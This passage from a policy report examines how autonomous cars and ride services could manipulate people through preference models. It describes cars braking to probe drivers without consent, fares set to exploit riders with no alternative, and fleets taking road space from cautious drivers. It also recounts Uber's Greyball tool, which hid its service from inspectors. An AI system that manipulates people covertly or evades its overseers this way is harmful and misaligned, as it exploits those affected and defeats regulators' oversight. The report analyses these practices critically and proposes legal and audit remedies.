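Changing a driver's preferences can also weaken a courtesy term, which measures the driver's losses by their estimated preferences. Suppose a defensive driver counts a close merge as a loss of 4, but after months of close merges counts it as a loss of 1. If the car updates its estimate, its penalty for merging closely falls by three-quarters, so it has less reason to leave room. Using the driver's original preferences would prevent this, but a car that meets a stranger has no record of them.

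The case of the aggressive driver is easier to settle than the rider's, because aggressive driving endangers other people, whose safety matters whichever of the driver's preferences count. Such a change in the driver's preferences is still only a possibility. Participants in Sagheb and colleagues' experiment learned to resist the car, but the points system fixed their goals, so the experiment shows a change in strategy, not in preferences.

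Companies could ask people whether they want to change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking social media users how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month and, after a change, whether they approve of it. A ride service could ask its riders similar questions. But a person's approval may result from the influence, and a company can't ask these questions of a driver its car encounters for a few seconds.

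### Partial remedies

The courtesy term makes a car less willing to inconvenience other drivers, but it deals only with harm. A car could be courteous and still test a driver secretly and without consent. Designers also have to decide how much courtesy a stranger deserves compared with a paying passenger. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* says it is fair for the car to take its passenger's needs into account.

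Disclosure would help riders more than drivers, because riders can have time to read a screen. Beside the fare, a ride service could explain that the cheaper route takes ten minutes longer, that the discount is meant to reduce congestion, and that the service will use the rider's choice to set future fares. This would make the offer less covert, but it wouldn't give anyone a better alternative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* studies whether an interface that exposes manipulation can counter a chatbot's effect on its users' beliefs. A ride service could use a similar interface.

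A nearby driver doesn't have that time. The "self-driving" signs in the Maryland experiment distracted many passing drivers, so a sign announcing a test could be dangerous. It could also spoil the test by alerting a distracted driver. Companies could instead publish what their cars do to test drivers and how often. This would let the public object, but it wouldn't let an individual driver avoid a test.

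Opt-outs have a similar limitation. A ride service could let people book at the ordinary fares without adding their choices to a profile. A nearby driver's connected car could signal autonomous cars not to probe it, but this would protect only people with connected cars, and it might let companies track them. Some drivers might also use the signal to make autonomous cars hold back.

Designers could limit probing without requiring anything from the human driver. They could allow a test only if its result would change what the car did next, a condition that the 2016 reward doesn't impose. They could also require the car to watch before it probes, and cap how close a probe may bring it to another vehicle. These limits would prevent many pointless tests, but the remaining tests would still take place without the driver's consent, and often with drivers whose reactions the car was least able to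 predict.

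## Misuse of preference models and the law on it

Limits on probing depend on the designer wanting them. Someone with other aims can keep the same model of riders or drivers and change only the objective.

### Changing what the model is for

The fare research assumes a benevolent planner. A company that cared only about revenue would instead choose the fare p that maximises:

expected revenue = p × P(rider accepts | p)

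Suppose it offers a single 20-minute ride to the time-valuing rider from the earlier examples, who scores the ride at −4 − 0.2p. If the rider's alternative scores −6, the best fare is $10, and the rider accepts half the time. If the alternative scores −9, perhaps because the rider has no other way home, the best fare is about $19.60 even though the ride costs the same to provide, and the rider still accepts 75% of the time.

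A fleet could exploit cautious drivers in a similar way. In the earlier example of a car edging into a lane, the driver's reward was −b² − 3(a − b)², and the driver braked by 0.75 for each unit the car moved over. For a more cautious driver, with a 9 in place of the 3, the braking rises to 0.9 and the car's score for edging in rises from +0.5 to +0.8 per unit. For a bolder driver, with 0.5 in place of the 3, the braking falls to 0.33 and the score is −0.33, so the car stays in its lane. A car that estimates each driver's weights would therefore take space from the drivers most willing to yield, even if no one programmed it to target them.

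There is no public evidence that any fleet does this deliberately. The loss to each driver would be small and hard to notice, but a million such merges a day, each delaying another driver by two seconds, would add up to about 560 hours of delay daily. Such a fleet might also teach cautious drivers to close gaps, as the participants in Sagheb and colleagues' experiment learned to do.

Even a routing system with a benevolent objective can cause harm if an outsider feeds it false data. Suppose two roads both take 30 minutes and drivers are evenly split between them. If false reports add four minutes to the estimate for one road, the route-choice rule described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.5 per minute, sends 88% of the next drivers to the other road. That road may then become congested, and the people stuck on it never see the false reports. The damage grows with the number of vehicles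 that rely on the same estimates. Operators can check reports against independent road sensors and limit how much traffic any one source can redirect, but this slows their response to real accidents.

### Uber's prompts to its drivers

*Uber Is Using Psychological Tricks to Influence Its Drivers* (Shen, 2017) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that Uber employed hundreds of social scientists and data scientists to experiment with video-game techniques and other subtle ways of influencing its drivers. *How Uber uses psychological tricks to push its drivers' buttons* (Hot Air, 2017) quotes the investigation's description of two of these methods. Because some drivers set themselves earnings goals, Uber alerted them when they tried to log off that they were close to a target. It also offered drivers their next fare early, much as Netflix automatically loads the next programme.

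Uber used a general tendency to work toward targets to influence when drivers stopped work. According to the Times, Uber's methods sometimes led people to drive at hours and in places that paid them less. The reporting shows that Uber experimented on these decisions, but not how many extra hours people worked or that Uber had a separate preference model for each driver.

Offering the next fare early can also help drivers, because it reduces the unpaid time between trips. The log-off alert is harder to defend, since it appears when a driver has already decided to stop.

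### Greyball

Uber's Greyball tool modelled who people were rather than what they wanted. Uber used data from its app and other techniques to identify officials and evade them in cities including Paris, Boston and Las Vegas, according to a Times report quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. According to Inverse's *Uber Admits to Using 'Greyball' Tool to Avoid Public Scrutiny*, local managers drew a boundary around authorities' offices and monitored accounts there. The app showed flagged users cars that didn't exist, and Uber discouraged drivers from picking those users up. This made it hard for inspectors to catch anyone driving illegally.

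The evidence that Uber used Greyball is strong, because four current and former employees described the program and provided documents, and Uber admitted using it. The tool's purpose is more disputed. According to the magazine Reason, Uber said Greyball denied rides to people who violated its terms of service or disrupted the system. Both explanations can be true, because the tool works on any user account a manager flags.

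### What tests of personalised pricing have shown

Consumer Reports (2026) described tests of Uber and Lyft fares in a July 2026 letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Volunteers checked fares on 30 routes across 17 states, generally within six minutes of one another. The median gap between the highest and lowest fare for the same route was 42.4%, and on several routes the highest fare was more than double the lowest. Nearly half the prices included a discount, but 12.4% of the discounted prices were higher than the median undiscounted price for the same ride.

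The tests show that people see very different fares for the same trip, but not that personal data causes the differences. Both companies deny personalising base fares, and Uber told Consumer Reports that its prices change nearly every second. Random variation would also produce a wide gap between the highest and lowest of many fares. A better test would check fares repeatedly from the same accounts. If fares were random, each of ten accounts would get the highest fare about one time in ten, so an account that got it far more often would be evidence of personalisation.

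Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* reports a stronger claim by the New York City Council. The Council alleges that a major ride company raises fares when a customer's phone battery is low, and attributes the claim to a behavioural economist who used to work there. Uber and Lyft both deny basing prices on behaviour.

Grocery prices raise the same difficulty. IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* describes an investigation in which nearly 400 volunteers bought identical baskets through Instacart, a delivery service. About 74% of items had more than one price, with gaps of up to 23%. Instacart said it had been running randomised tests, and ended them in December 2025. Customers' reactions to random prices are the data a company would need to fit a choice model, even though the prices themselves aren't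 personalised.

Regulators also know little about how companies use personal data to set prices. In January 2025, the FTC reported that retailers were hiring outside firms to help individualise online prices using shoppers' locations and browsing histories (Los Angeles Times, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal*, 2026). The commission has since disowned that study, saying it examined only middlemen and "learned nothing" about actual pricing decisions (AJC, *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*, 2026). In October 2026, it ordered nine companies, including Uber and Lyft, to explain how they set prices and pay. They have 45 days from receiving the orders to answer, so there are no findings yet.

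### New York's disclosure rule and proposed bans

New York requires a notice beside some personalised prices. Under New York State Senate's *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025), a business that uses a consumer's personal data to set a price by algorithm must state, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The rule took effect in November 2025, and a federal judge upheld it against a free-speech challenge, according to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*.

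Under a narrow exemption for ride services, location data doesn't count as personal data if the service uses it solely to calculate a fare from mileage and trip time. A fare based only on the length of the route therefore doesn't require a notice, but a fare that also uses a rider's estimated value of time does. A profiling discount would require one too, although the notice wouldn't reveal that the service had designed the offer to learn about the rider. It is less clear whether the equal fares in *The Green Choice* require a notice, since they depend on riders' learned preferences but are the same for everyone.

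The state legislature passed a much stronger bill, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026. On 1 December, the state's main business lobby was still urging the governor to veto it, according to *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto* (Bolt, 2026). The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025), would ban algorithms that use personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing, and would ban collecting personal data for that purpose. Equal fares would be lawful, and a service could still use the location a rider knowingly shares to assess local supply and demand.

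The bill would probably ban a profiling discount. It allows discounts based solely on a customer's purchase history with the company, provided the company discloses the criteria and gives the discount to everyone who meets them. A service that chooses offers for what it expects to learn could meet that condition only by advertising a discount for riders whose preferences it is unsure about. A choice model also uses the options a rider turned down, and it is doubtful whether these count as purchase history. The attorney general's office takes a narrow view of permitted discounts. It says the bill would not allow a discount that entices someone to complete a purchase already in their cart, according to WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026).

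Offering a discount to riders chosen at random might avoid the ban on personalised prices, since no personal data would determine who got it. But if the service kept each rider's response to personalise later fares, it would break the ban on collecting data for that purpose.

New York City's council passed a similar ban on 12 November 2026. The mayor supports it and has 30 days to act, and the ban would take effect a year after becoming law. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) notes that, unlike the state bill, it would let customers ask what personal data a business considered in setting a price, and how.

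### Other American rules on prices and pay

Most of the other new state laws would not cover ride services. *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a survey by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a Maryland law on food sales and a New Jersey law on groceries. From July 2027, Connecticut will ban personalised pricing by retailers and delivery services and require other online sellers to disclose it, but generally not when the price is discounted. A discount that a ride service bases on profiling could therefore escape both the ban and the disclosure rule.

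The FTC's proposed policy, published in August 2026, is better suited to that case. Where customers expect a price not to depend on their personal data, a business would have to disclose that it does, on what basis, and what types of data it used. National Law Review's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing* explains that the commission thinks a company could mislead people by letting them mistake a discount based on their income or shopping behaviour for a loyalty reward. Calling a profiling offer a promotion could mislead riders in the same way. One of the commission's examples, a ride company that charges more because the customer hasn't installed a competing app, is very close to the $19.60 fare above. However, the policy is only a proposal, and the commission acknowledges that it has no general power to ban personalised pricing.

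These laws concern prices, so they would not have stopped Uber's prompts to its drivers. Colorado legislators passed a bill in 2026 that also covered personalised wages, but the governor vetoed it on 2 June (Colorado General Assembly, *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting*, 2026). Even that bill dealt with how much a company pays, not messages that persuade people to keep working. The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closer, because it requires member states to stop platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law.

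### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans some manipulative uses of AI outright. The main provision has several conditions, and a practice must meet all of them:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
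- It causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

A profiling discount would rarely cause significant harm, and the Act's preamble says that common, lawful commercial practices should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It could apply to a service that charged poor riders more because they had no alternative, but again only if the pricing distorted their behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm.

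Braking to test a driver's attention fits the first condition better, because the driver may take the brake lights for a real warning. A crash would be a significant harm, but it may not be "reasonably likely", since no single probe is likely to hurt anyone. A large fleet's probes, however, could cause dozens of dangerous reactions a year, as in the earlier example. The Act covers harm to groups, which supports counting the harm from the whole fleet's probes together.

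However, the ban in Article 5 may not apply to cars. The Act exempts high-risk AI in products under EU vehicle-approval law from most of its provisions and leaves the matter to vehicle regulation. Read literally, this includes an exemption from Article 5.

### Rules on how automated vehicles drive

Ordinary traffic law limits probing more directly. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries but not the United States, forbids drivers to brake abruptly unless safety requires it. Braking hard to see how someone reacts would violate this rule. A company might argue that finding distracted drivers is a safety purpose, but that argument is weak if the car could have kept its distance instead. Slowing gently or drifting within the lane would usually be legal.

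Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. This closes a gap in enforcement, but it doesn't cover most nudges, because they don't break traffic laws.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is still bringing into force, sets a broader standard. Its safety principles must aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The second aim could cover harm to people who don't use automated vehicles, such as drivers who become more aggressive after these vehicles repeatedly test their reactions. But this aim guides the approval and monitoring of vehicles and doesn't give an individual driver a legal claim over an unwanted test.

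None of these rules covers a fleet that legally sends thousands of cars down one road. Competition law might apply if several companies did this together. Since January 2026, California has banned the use of pricing algorithms that draw on competitors' data as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Rival services that shared data and jointly raised fares could break that law even if their aim was to reduce congestion on a road.

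| Rule | Profiling discount | Probing manoeuvre | Fleet-wide routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure rule | Requires a notice | No effect | Applies only if a fare uses the rider's own data |
| One Fair Price Act, if signed | Probably bans it | No effect | Allows equal fares |
| FTC proposal | Requires disclosure of the basis | No effect | Applies only to personalised fares |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Unlikely to apply | Could apply, but vehicles may be exempt | Unlikely to apply |
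| Traffic and vehicle-safety law | No effect | Bans abrupt or unsafe moves | Little effect |

### What an auditor would need to see

Nobody watching from the street can tell whether a car braked to avoid a hazard, to benefit its passenger or to test the driver behind. To find out, an auditor would need the car's objective, including the weight on every term, for each software version the company has used. A reward for slowing someone down or for gaining information about them would be clear evidence of planned influence.

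The auditor would need logs as well as the objective, because a car may cut in simply to reach its own goal sooner. The logs would have to record what the car observed, what it believed about the driver, which plans it compared and what reaction it predicted to each. The auditor could then rerun the decision with the driver's reaction held fixed. In the earlier example, the score for edging in would fall from +0.5 to −1, which would show that the plan depended on the driver giving way. Rerunning the decision without the reward for information would show whether the move was a probe.

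For fares, the logs should record every offer a rider saw, including those they declined, and the data used to set each fare. An auditor could then recalculate a fare for the same trip at the same moment using another rider's profile. If the fare changed, the profile affected it. Consumer Reports' volunteers could not establish this from outside the company.

The FTC's October orders are the closest existing model. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes how companies use personal data to set prices*, the orders require companies to hand over the formulas, software and data behind prices, job assignments and pay, and to report when employees override the results. Companies must also provide the wording of what they told customers and workers, and say where and when they told them.

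Auditing a fleet's routing policy requires different evidence, since the people the policy delays may not be the fleet's customers. An auditor would have to combine the fleet's route assignments with the city's traffic counts, and preferably compare days when the policy was on with days when it was off.

Greyball is a reason not to rely on test rides alone. A company that can recognise an inspector's account can show the inspector a different service. Auditors therefore need accounts that the company can't identify, as well as records taken directly from the live system. Those records would reveal where people travel and how they react under pressure, so auditors should work without names or number plates where they can, particularly those of nearby drivers, who never agreed to give the company any data.
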